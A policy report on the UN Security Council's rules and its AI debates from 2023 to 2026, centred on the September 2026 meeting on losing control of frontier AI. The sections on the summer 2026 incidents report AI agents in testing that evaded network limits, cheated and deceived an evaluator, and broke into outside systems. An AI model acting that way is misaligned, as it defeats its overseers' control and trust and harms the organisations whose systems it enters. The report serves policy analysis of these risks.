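# The UN Security Council, its permanent members and catastrophic risk from frontier AI

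## How the Security Council works and what is meant by frontier AI risk

The United Nations Security Council is the UN organ responsible for international peace and security, and the only one that can order all member states to act. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are its permanent members, and each can veto its substantive decisions. The Council first debated artificial intelligence in July 2023, and in September 2026 it held its first meeting on the danger that humans lose control of advanced AI systems. To judge whether the five permanent members could act together to prevent an AI catastrophe, or whether their vetoes make that hopeless, we first need to understand the Council's rules, which date from 1945, and what sort of catastrophe is at issue.

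### Members, duty and presidency

The Council has fifteen members. The General Assembly, in which every UN member state has a vote, elects ten of them for two-year terms, and they cannot stand for immediate re-election. Under Chapter V of the United Nations Charter, the UN's members give the Council "primary responsibility for the maintenance of international peace and security" (Article 24) and agree to carry out its decisions (Article 25). Article 24 also binds the Council to the purposes and principles of the UN, which limits its powers, at least on paper. The article does not confine the Council's responsibility to particular weapons or technologies. It is a separate legal question whether an AI risk can amount to a "threat to the peace" under Article 39, a finding that would allow the Council to impose binding measures.

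The presidency passes every month to the next member in English alphabetical order, so each member's turn comes every fifteen months and an elected member gets one or two in its term. The president chairs the meetings, approves the provisional agenda and plans the month's work. Presidents usually add events on subjects they care about, which diplomats call "signature events", after consulting the other fourteen members, according to *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), a guide by the New York research group Security Council Report. Russia chose two for October 2025, according to the same group's *Security Council Working Methods*. In September 2025 South Korea, then an elected member, used its presidency to hold an open debate on AI, chaired by President Lee Jae Myung, as Klare (2025) reported in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A country without a permanent seat can in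 this way oblige the five permanent members to state their views on AI in public, though not to agree to anything.

### Voting

Article 27 of the Charter distinguishes procedural decisions from all others. A procedural decision, such as adopting a meeting's agenda or inviting an outside speaker, needs nine of the fifteen votes, and permanent members have no veto. Procedural votes are rare because members settle most of these matters by consensus. The Council held ten between 2014 and 2018, of which seven concerned an agenda item, including four on human rights in North Korea. A permanent member that opposes discussing AI therefore cannot veto a meeting on it, and can block one only by keeping the number of supporters below nine.

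On everything else a decision needs nine votes in favour and no permanent member voting against. The Charter requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members", but by long practice the Council counts a permanent member's abstention or absence as concurring. The most extreme recent case is resolution 2504 of January 2020, on aid deliveries into Syria, which the Council adopted with four permanent members abstaining and only one voting in favour. That had last happened in 1973, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website that updates the standard manual on the subject. Abstention matters for AI because it lets a permanent member that dislikes a text avoid endorsing it without blocking it.

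A resolution needs nine votes, so the five permanent members cannot adopt one by themselves even when they all agree. Any seven elected members can defeat a resolution by withholding their votes.

The Charter has one rule that limits members' votes on matters in which they have a stake. A party to a dispute must abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes. The rule has fallen out of use, with the last such abstention in 1960, and it never applied to Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and force. A permanent member whose own AI companies had caused an international emergency could therefore veto binding measures.

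The United Nations, in *Voting System*, explains that the five permanent members have a veto because of their key roles in founding the organisation and the part the drafters expected them to go on playing. Security Council Report says more bluntly in its handbook that the big powers made the veto a condition of creating the UN, so that nobody could take decisions on peace and security without their support or at least their acquiescence.

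### What the Council can issue

The Council's options range from orders that bind every state to meetings that leave no official record. The table ranks them by strength.

| Output | What it takes | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution under Chapter VII | Nine votes, no permanent member against | Can bind all UN members; can impose sanctions or authorise force |
| Other resolution | The same vote | Formal decision, often a recommendation or request |
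| Presidential statement | Consent of all fifteen | Formal decision, mainly political in weight |
| Press statement | Consent of all fifteen | Not a decision; a shared political message |
| Open debate | A president willing to schedule it; nine votes if a member objects | No agreed text; a public record of what each state said |
| Arria-formula meeting | An invitation from one or more members | No official outcome |

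The boundary between the first two rows is not sharp. The Council does not have to name the article or chapter under which it acts, and it has sometimes left this ambiguous. Article 25 covers all of the Council's "decisions", whichever chapter they rest on, so whether a paragraph of a resolution binds member states depends largely on whether it decides something or merely urges it.

Specialists also disagree about how to classify presidential statements. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2012) pointed out that the Council's rules of procedure recognise only the resolution as a means of communicating its decisions or views. Sievers and Daws (2019), in *Understanding Notes by the President as "decisions" of the Security Council*, answer that the word "resolution" appears nowhere in the Charter and that the Council can decide in any format it likes. Their view fits the practice better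 and is also the one used in the 2019 handbook. But a presidential statement on AI would be a poor way to make a reluctant government do anything, since that government would have had to consent to every line.

Consent of all fifteen has an odd effect. A presidential statement is weaker than a resolution and in one respect harder to get, because a single elected member can stop it. A permanent member that would quietly abstain on a resolution also has no way to abstain on a statement while the text is under negotiation. It must go along or object. (Members have occasionally dissociated themselves from a statement after the president had read it out, and the statement stood.)

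Arria-formula meetings come last in the table because they need nobody's permission. They are named after Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador. In March 1992 he wanted the Council to hear a Bosnian Croat priest who had witnessed the war in Bosnia. No existing format allowed it, so Arria invited the members to meet the priest over coffee in the delegates' lounge. The format still suits speakers whom the Council would struggle to invite formally, and attendance is optional for members.

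### Clubs, treaty bodies and summits

A great-power club is a small group of powerful states that settles matters among its members by consent and then gets other states to accept the result. The classic case is the Concert of Europe, in which the main European powers managed crises through conferences after Napoleon's defeat. Membership depends on power, and the club needs no written rules. Every member in effect has a veto, because an agreement that one great power rejects is worth little to the others.

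The International Atomic Energy Agency, a treaty body, rests on a statute that states accept when they join, and it has a permanent staff and standing procedures that apply to small and large members alike. Such a body can keep working when major powers quarrel, which a club cannot, but it takes a long time to build. A summit, such as the one on AI safety that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, lasts a day or two, and the host chooses the guests. It usually ends in a declaration with no legal force, and whether anything follows depends on someone offering to host the next one.

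*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) follows the political scientist Vincent Pouliot in distinguishing multilateral diplomacy in the full sense, which is inclusive, institutionalised and based on principles that apply to everyone, from "minilateral" groups and concerts of powers.

The Security Council falls between these types. It rests on a treaty and gives ten seats to elected members, whose votes the five permanent members need, but the five often behave like a club. One member, the "penholder", drafts the Council's texts on a given subject. Since about 2010, the penholder has mostly been Britain, France or the United States. According to the handbook, the penholder usually clears its draft with the other two, and the three then negotiate with China and Russia. The elected members see the text only after that, often shortly before the vote.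 In late 2018, fifteen elected and incoming members wrote to the Council's president to ask for a fairer division of the work. The five also meet without the other ten, most relevantly in the talks on nuclear weapons that they have held since 2009.

### The General Assembly's two AI bodies

The UN's standing bodies on AI belong to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In September 2024 an advisory group to the Secretary-General proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and governments committed to both in the Global Digital Compact the same month. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that followed, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly created the two bodies without a vote, through resolution 79/325 (*Terms of reference and modalities*).

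The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members. The General Assembly appoints them for three years on the Secretary-General's recommendation, and they serve as individuals. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may be UN employees. They assess existing research and publish one summary report a year, along with shorter briefs on particular topics when they see fit. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a danger but may not tell governments how to respond. Its founding resolution gives it no right to inspect laboratories or demand data from companies. Its first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

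The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and other interested parties that lasts at most two days. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* as its scientific starting point. It next meets in New York in May 2027. Each session ends with a non-binding summary by its two co-chairs. The co-chairs of the 2027 session must also consult governments to seek "common understandings" on priorities.

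The resolution keeps both bodies out of military matters. Klare noted the result in September 2025, when the Council discussed AI in war but the Assembly left the subject out of its discussion a day later. The Assembly may reconsider the terms of both bodies when it reviews the Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

### Frontier AI, misuse and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Examples include OpenAI's large models, which can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A program that only reads X-rays doesn't qualify, however well it reads them. Because the technology keeps improving, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now. At the Bletchley summit, governments accepted that general-purpose AI might do "serious, even catastrophic, harm",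 and Natorski writes that they were worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

When the Panel published its first report in July 2026, Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophe "either on its own or due to malicious users" (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

Catastrophic misuse occurs when people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm. For example, a small group with little training in biology might use a model to guide it through making and releasing a dangerous pathogen. The system does what its users ask, and the fault lies with them and with whoever left the capability unguarded. The Council has a precedent for addressing this kind of problem in resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors.

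*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. It does not require anyone to intend harm. The Panel's example is a set of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that were going through cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI between May and July 2026. No human directed the agents' individual steps. According to the Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, they got round network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

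People stopped the agents, so the incident was not a severe loss of control. According to Bengio, however, three conditions for one occurred together outside a laboratory: the agents had a goal that conflicted with what the developers intended, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The Panel does not estimate how likely a severe case is or when one might happen.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject this reading. They see a company's failure of oversight, and object that the Panel has turned it into a technical mystery while leaving aside corporate liability, a remedy with a long record. They have a point about the facts, which the Panel partly concedes, since its own "default interpretation" is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. But negligence explains how the agents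 got out, not why they tried to deceive an evaluator. The Panel's deeper worry is that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions. Better network security would contain such agents only as long as they could not defeat it.

The disagreement matters for the Security Council's role. If the problem is corporate negligence, the natural authority is a court or regulator with power over the company, and the Council has little to add. The Panel thinks a local failure could spread across borders. It therefore raises the possibility that collective security now depends partly on AI safety, which would no longer be a question for companies alone.

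## The Council's first AI meetings, 2023 to 2025

Governments had argued for three years over whether AI is a matter of collective security before the Panel took up the question. The Council held three formal meetings on AI between July 2023 and September 2025, as well as informal ones. Before that, its members had discussed AI only in wider meetings on technology, starting in 2021, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

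| Date | Called by (chair) | Briefers besides the Secretary-General | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023, 9381st meeting | Britain (James Cleverly, foreign secretary) | Jack Clark, Yi Zeng | No agreed text |
| 19 December 2024, 9821st meeting | United States (Antony Blinken, secretary of state) | Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li | No agreed text |
| 24 September 2025, 10005th meeting | South Korea (President Lee Jae Myung) | Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi | No agreed text; four members issued their own statement in December |

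The UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), the verbatim record of the July 2023 meeting, covers the whole meeting and contains no draft text or vote on one. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in August, lists the Council's documents on the subject up to then: the records of the 2023 and 2024 meetings and one presidential statement, which came from neither meeting. The United Nations' summary of the September 2025 debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, covers speeches and mentions no decision.

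On 21 October 2024 the Council adopted a presidential statement, drafted by Switzerland, on science and technology in general. Members committed to considering scientific advances more systematically, particularly where they affect peace and security. The statement was the closest the Council came in these years to an agreed text on AI, but it does not oblige anyone to act on AI specifically.

### July 2023: Britain opens the subject

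A presidency steers a debate by circulating a concept note beforehand. Britain's ambassador, Woodward (2023), put three questions to the members in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*. The first was how they could promote safe and responsible AI. The second was how AI could improve the UN's own peace and security work, and what precautions that would need. The third was how the Council could better monitor and prevent the risk that AI makes conflicts worse.

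Two sentences of the note dealt with catastrophic risk. Woodward wrote that many leading experts had warned that more general AI, "as yet undeveloped", might endanger humanity. She then listed some "AI frontier risks": biosecurity, cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction. The list consists of things people might do with AI and does not include loss of control. Britain suggested that Council members give experts a platform, affirm the value of cooperation and take AI into account in future mandates and resolutions, but it did not propose that the Council take any measures.

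Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, told the Council that governments could not leave the technology to private firms. He warned that AI could be misused, citing biological weapons as an example, and that it was unpredictable because developers did not understand their own systems. He compared them to people building engines without knowing the science of combustion. He proposed testing as the remedy. There were then no standards for testing frontier systems for misuse or safety, so companies knew far more about their products than the governments that were supposed to hold them to account. Clark's advice was for national regulators, and he made no specific request of the Council.

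Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said he was giving a personal view, went much further. He argued that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction, because people have found no way to protect themselves from systems that exploit human weaknesses. He said that nobody had given a future superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind, and he thought a solution might take decades. He also made the day's only institutional proposal for the Council itself, a working group on near-term and long-term AI problems. He reasoned that experts could agree on the science more easily than diplomats and then advise the members. None of the fifteen members took up the idea in their statements.

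Council members were mostly interested in subjects other than catastrophic risk. Thirteen of the fifteen (all but Brazil and Ecuador) raised disinformation or false information, and most described how AI could help with peacekeeping, mediation or early warning. Autonomous weapons came up repeatedly. Only Britain, Brazil and Albania mentioned that AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction.

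Among the elected members, only Mozambique and Ecuador discussed the control of AI itself at length. Mozambique's minister said that some models already had capabilities that their creators could not understand or control, and that states should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. Ecuador's ambassador raised the question of how to ensure that AI serves people rather than destroying them, which researchers call the alignment problem. Albania attributed such warnings to people who were "more alarmist". Of the permanent members, China came closest to the subject when it asked that humankind keep the ability to pause AI at critical moments.

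### The follow-up meetings

The first follow-up to the July meeting was narrower. On 19 December 2023, seven weeks after the Bletchley Park summit, Albania and the United Arab Emirates convened an Arria-formula meeting on AI's part in hate speech, disinformation and misinformation. Denmark, speaking for the eight Nordic and Baltic states, welcomed it as a sequel to the July meeting (Permanent Mission of Denmark to the UN, *Joint Nordic-Baltic statement at UNSC Arria-formula meeting on Artificial Intelligence*). Albania and the United Arab Emirates both left the Council at the end of December, so they had little time to do more.

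The United States called the next formal meeting a year later. According to Security Council Report's summary, it asked in its concept note how states could ensure responsible AI, how they could govern AI while narrowing the digital divide, how they could identify and reduce risks without creating a patchwork of rules that would hamper innovation, and what safeguards military AI needed. The question about risks left room for speakers to raise loss of control but did not prompt them to. Washington's choice of briefers did not encourage that discussion either. They included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and one of the best-known critics of the view that AI threatens human survival, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who co-directs an institute on "human-centered" AI.

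On 4 April 2025 Greece, France and South Korea held another Arria-formula meeting, co-sponsored by Armenia, Italy and the Netherlands. The UN's description says the meeting aimed to find practical responses for the UN and the Council, including regulation, non-proliferation and ways to stop the diversion of AI capabilities in the military domain. This aim was more concrete than that of any of the formal meetings.

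Security Council Report found that most participating members wanted the Council to stay engaged. One noted that the Council had at times told its committees to review threats from new technologies periodically, and suggested that the whole Council do the same. This suggestion resembles Yi Zeng's working group but is more modest, since it needs no new body. Another member stressed sovereignty and objected to using AI to interfere in other states' internal affairs.

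### September 2025: the extinction argument returns

South Korea made its meeting an open debate, so states outside the Council could speak, and several sent presidents or prime ministers. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four questions from the concept note: how states could use and guide AI for peace, how the Council could help ensure that the use of AI complied with international law, how the Council could strengthen existing initiatives, and what were "the most immediate risks posed by the misuse of AI". The wording of the last question left out loss of control, which is not a form of misuse and which most governments in 2025 did not consider an immediate risk.

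Yoshua Bengio told the Council that some AI systems might surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years if current trends continued, according to the United Nations transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He described three dangers from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that he chairs: the concentration of power in a few companies or countries, malicious use, and misalignment, which at its extreme means loss of control. Scientists did not know how to make AI reliably follow instructions, he said, and he thought it could end up operating "irreversibly outside of anyone's control". He said governments should plan for this even if the probability was small.

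Bengio's practical advice was closer to the Council's usual business than Clark's had been. He called for software and hardware to verify compliance, similar to what states had developed for nuclear arms, because states that distrust each other will not rely on an agreement they cannot check. He also backed a call by more than 200 experts and public figures for international "red lines" on unacceptable uses and behaviour of AI.

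Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, was concerned that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, and that those models work less well in many languages other than English. She wanted public money for smaller systems that learn from less data and for computing resources that researchers everywhere could share. Several African members shared her concern. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa had 18 per cent of the world's people and 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data.

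Speakers in the debate often used the phrase "human control", but seldom in Bengio's sense. For António Guterres, the Secretary-General, it meant that a person must decide when a weapon is used. A government can require that and still have no policy on a general-purpose system that its developers cannot stop. President Lee did warn of AI escaping human control, but the results he described were disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks, all of which require people to carry them out. Britain's deputy prime minister said that superintelligence was on the horizon, while the American representative listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endanger progress.

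### What the Secretary-General asked for

Guterres spoke at all three formal meetings. In July 2023 he told the Council that AI's own creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks, and that failing to act would be a dereliction of duty. He also welcomed calls for a new UN body, inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's civil aviation agency and its climate science panel, to administer agreed mechanisms for monitoring and governing AI.

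Guterres did not get the agency he wanted. The advisory group he set up that October declined to recommend one for the time being, but added that if the risks grew, states might need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement. By September 2025 Guterres was presenting the scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which have no such powers, as the practical tools. An agency was no longer among his four priorities for the Council, which were human control over the use of force, coherent regulation, the integrity of information in conflicts, and help for countries that lack AI skills and computing power.

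In July 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres called for states to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with international humanitarian law. He repeated the call in September 2025, but there was still no treaty at the end of that year. The talks on these weapons take place outside the Council, in a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an arms-control treaty.

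Guterres wanted general agreement that humans must always control the use of nuclear weapons, and he suggested that governments settle this at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. In the Pact adopted there, governments agreed to keep assessing the risks and opportunities of military AI. A year later, Guterres told the Council again that any decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with humans. By the end of 2025 the Council had adopted nothing on human control of nuclear weapons, although its five permanent members are the states best placed to promise it.

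The Secretary-General had more success with the military uses of AI in general. In 2023 he had asked for a multilateral process to develop norms for them. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, drafted by the Netherlands and South Korea, which affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked him for a report. In the Assembly's First Committee, 165 states had supported the draft, including every member of the Security Council except Russia, which voted against it but has no veto in the Assembly. He delivered the report in 2025 and urged states to begin a dedicated process.

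### What the elected members wanted

In 2023 the elected members disagreed about whether the Council should deal with AI at all. Brazil thought it was premature to treat a mostly civilian technology as a security matter and wanted the long-term discussion held in the General Assembly. Ghana agreed with Brazil that all UN members had an equal stake in the rules. Switzerland and Malta thought the Council had a duty to watch for threats, although Switzerland wanted the Council to take its legal guidance from the Assembly. The United Arab Emirates asked for common rules soon but warned against having too many. Ecuador wanted a binding international framework.

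The elected members of 2025 asked more of the Council, but mostly about AI in war. Sierra Leone's foreign minister said the Council could promote safeguards "to retain human agency in military uses", Newsday reported. Pakistan's defence minister cited the autonomous munitions used in that year's fighting with India and argued that AI leaves less time for diplomacy. Somalia wanted regular monitoring of emerging AI threats. The Greek prime minister said the Council must "rise to govern the age of AI", as it had done with nuclear weapons, but did not say what that would involve.

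Slovenia made the most practical proposal, which was for the Secretary-General to brief the Council regularly on AI developments that affect peace and security. The Council would then have discussed AI regardless of which member held the presidency. But Slovenia had only three months left on the Council. None of the ten elected members that spoke in July 2023 still had a seat in September 2025, so only the five permanent members attended all three formal meetings. An elected member has at most two years to find eight other votes for a proposal, and its successors may not share its interest.

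On 31 December 2025, the last day of its term on the Council, Slovenia published the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security* with Denmark, France and Greece. The four members recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and security, said that the use of AI must comply with international law, and undertook to "remain seized" of (keep considering) what AI means for the Council's mandate. They described AI as an "enabler" of threats, including cyber and information threats, and took no position on how to govern it.

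*The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, by Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, defends the vagueness. Members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in governing AI, and Pytlak thinks a text that avoids the question lets interested members monitor the dangers without a fight over jurisdiction. That may be a sound tactic, but only the four European Union states then on the Council signed. They can bind only themselves, and they were five votes short of a resolution. Britain, which had called the first meeting, did not sign, and neither did South Korea, which had called the latest one and whose term ended the same day.

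## The September 2026 meeting on loss of control and what followed

France, one of the four countries behind the December statement, held the Council's presidency in September 2026. It called a ministerial meeting for the 23rd, during the week when heads of government come to New York for the General Assembly. The meeting's purpose was narrower than its official theme, "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". Security Council Report described it as the first Council meeting to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, also describes the meeting this way and includes the potential loss of human control among those risks.

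At the earlier meetings, loss of control came up mainly because Yi Zeng and Yoshua Bengio raised it, and the countries in the chair had not asked about it. It was the reason for the September 2026 meeting, and France chose its guests accordingly. Besides Bengio, it invited Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, one of the victims. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting. He later wrote in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that he had decided to summon the executives. The Council's rules only let it invite outside speakers, not summon them. Altman came in person, while Amodei and Delangue spoke by video link.

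### The incidents of summer 2026

Barrot writes that the summer's incidents prompted the meeting. The first was the break-in at Hugging Face that the Scientific Panel had used as its example. He writes that it lasted from 9 to 13 July and that the OpenAI models were looking for the answers to the exercise they were working on. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face, in its own reconstruction, counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a public library of software components.

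Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. Barrot describes a series of events in which several versions of Claude entered a company's infrastructure without permission and tried to send out malicious code, although they should have had no internet access. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

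These incidents are good evidence that developers could not reliably contain their own agents. The failures happened at two leading companies within a few months, and both companies acknowledged them. The incidents are weaker evidence about the worst case, since people stopped the agents.

Barrot adds that governments would be naive to think they know about every incident. Most of what they knew came from the companies involved, which had decided for themselves what to disclose and when. All four briefers proposed some remedy for this, though they disagreed about much else.

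### Bengio: licences and proof of safety

Bengio spoke first and criticized the companies the most harshly. He said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the companies' agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them. He named three global threats: catastrophic misuse (for example by terrorists), the concentration of power, and loss of control. He called the dangers "real and imminent", whereas a year earlier he had advised the Council to plan for loss of control even if its probability was small.

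He modelled his proposals on medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Under them, developers of frontier AI would need a licence and liability insurance, and would have to report all security incidents. They would also have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and then that it is safe to deploy.

The requirement to prove safety before training is strict because companies learn much of what a model can do by testing it once it exists. They would have to argue in advance from smaller models and from their safety methods. Bengio also told the Council that the companies have no convincing technical solutions to the risks they admit. If he is right, a regulator that applied his standard strictly would probably have to refuse a licence for today's most advanced systems.

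Compulsory insurance partly answers the criticism by Tucker and colleagues that the scientific panel had left aside corporate liability. An insurer that might have to pay for the next break-in has good reason to inspect a laboratory's security. But while insurance can cover a hacked company's losses, nobody could pay for those of a global catastrophe.

Bengio also asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one. Without a definition, each company decides whether to report an agent that escaped from a test but did no lasting damage.

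### Altman: common standards and secure channels

Altman said he largely agreed with Bengio but saw two main dangers, not three: that AI might come to decide the future in place of people, and that a small number of people or companies might gain too much power through it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and that companies should not train models unless they can make a strong case that the models will stay under human control.

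Those two statements are not quite consistent, because anyone who accepts a strong case rather than a proof accepts some remaining risk. The second statement is the one a company could apply, and it resembles Bengio's test for training. The important difference is that Bengio wants independent experts to judge the case, whereas Altman's rule, as he put it to the Council, would let a company judge its own.

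Above all, he asked governments for common standards for measuring what models can do, assessing their risks and keeping people in charge of them. Countries could then compare evidence and check one another's compliance. He also wanted fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other of new vulnerabilities. He said the standards should not protect established companies and should work for developers of both open and closed models.

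OpenAI had published its proposal for such standards the day before. Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts To Develop Technical Standards* (2026) reported that the company wanted the United States to lead the work. At the Council, Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. He pointed to past cases in which rival countries had cooperated over a powerful new technology, as Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported.

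### Amodei: start with what nobody would defend

Amodei named a different pair of risks. One was misuse, including the development of biological weapons, and the other was loss of control if AI capabilities grow faster than developers' ability to manage them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out his three areas for cooperation. He said countries should begin with narrow agreements that all can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They should also build systems for evaluating frontier models, so that states can judge what the models can do and verify each other's commitments. Finally, they should adopt common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, together with a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that matter for global security.

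The ban is the easiest of these to agree on, since no government openly wants AI-made biological weapons. But by itself it would also change the least, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any method. Governments still lack a way to know whether a given model could help a small group make one, and whether its developer has prevented this. Most of the ban's value would therefore depend on the evaluation and verification in Amodei's second proposal. These are much harder to achieve because companies and governments would have to let outsiders examine their most valuable systems.

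According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), Amodei told the Council that Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record of preventing these risks. He added that the problem was bigger than any one company. Anthropic's record may be the best, but it had just disclosed four break-ins of its own.

### Delangue: publish the records

Delangue, by contrast, concluded from the attack on Hugging Face that companies should not keep increasingly capable systems entirely behind closed doors. He suggested requiring them to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He saw the biggest risk as the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning that attackers might have better tools than defenders, and that a few companies and countries might have far more capable AI than anyone else. According to Xinhua, he wanted wider use of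 open-source AI tools to spread capabilities and control.

He also warned that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were human could frighten the public, and said such stories should not drive decisions. Barrot, the chairman, had already compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and to the dawn of the atomic age (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*).

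Delangue has a commercial interest in openness, since Hugging Face's business is hosting other people's models. But his case for sharing traces is strong, because outsiders who can read what an agent did do not have to rely on the developer's summary. Sharing traces also conflicts with Altman's secure channels. A trace of a successful break-in can show defenders what to repair and attackers what to try, so somebody must decide whether to release it to the public or only to a vetted group, and how soon.

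Open models are harder to reconcile with Bengio's plan. A regulator can suspend a company's licence and make it switch off a model that it runs on its own computers. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw it. Openness would reduce the concentration of power that Bengio, Altman and Delangue all worried about, but it would also make it harder to prevent the misuse that Bengio and Amodei feared.

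### Who would have to act

Borenstein and Peltz report that both Altman and Amodei wanted countries to set safeguards through the Security Council. But most of the briefers' proposals do not need the Council. The table shows the minimum each proposal would require.

| Proposal | Briefer | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| No company or country develops AI that could cause large-scale harm | Bengio | The Council, or a treaty that every capable state joins |
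| Ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | The Council, if the ban is to bind every state at once; a few states could begin |
| Licences and compulsory liability insurance | Bengio | A few states, each through its own laws |
| Shared reporting or notification of incidents | All four | A few states |
| Common standards for testing models | Altman, Amodei | A few states, with the companies |
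| Verification of capabilities and commitments | Altman, Amodei | The few states where the leading developers work |
| Secure channels for warnings | Altman | A few states, with infrastructure operators |
| Compulsory sharing of agent traces | Delangue | A few states; none if companies volunteer |
| No training without a strong case for human control | Altman | No state |
| Slowing down when safety requires it | Altman, Amodei | No state |
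| Wider use of open-source tools | Delangue | No state |

Only the items in the first two rows need the Council's special power to bind states that have not agreed to a rule. Resolution 1540 is the obvious model for the ban on biological weapons. A treaty could work even there, but it would take longer and would not bind states that did not join.

For much of the rest, agreement between the United States and China would matter more than agreement among the other thirteen Council members. Shortly before the meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries had discussed a possible "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Two weeks later, the Center on International Cooperation listed a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents among the main developments of the week of the meeting. The two governments had taken up a version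 of the one idea that all four briefers shared, without a Council vote. But a bilateral arrangement does little for a country such as Australia unless one of those governments chooses to pass on a warning.

Coalitions without the great powers have the opposite problem. On 22 September twenty countries, including Canada, issued a joint statement calling for stronger oversight of AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio addresses UN council* (2026). The same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate the technology. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so the kind of licensing Bengio wants would have little effect on them without American law, unless other large markets required a licence for entry.

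The proposals that don't depend on states could start at once, but they are also the hardest to check. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down on its own in the past and would do so again, and Amodei promised to slow down as much as necessary. ABC News pointed out that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for the industry to pace itself. This does not show bad faith, since both had promised to hold back a model only if they saw a threat. But an outsider cannot tell from a release alone whether a company found no danger or did not look very hard. Bengio told the Council that the companies could slow down, but that nobody should count on it.

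### The open debate of 24 November

The Council returned to AI two months later, in November, with an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Latvia held the presidency that month under the alphabetical rotation, so it controlled the schedule. The subject was broader than in September and included drones and disinformation as well as frontier AI.

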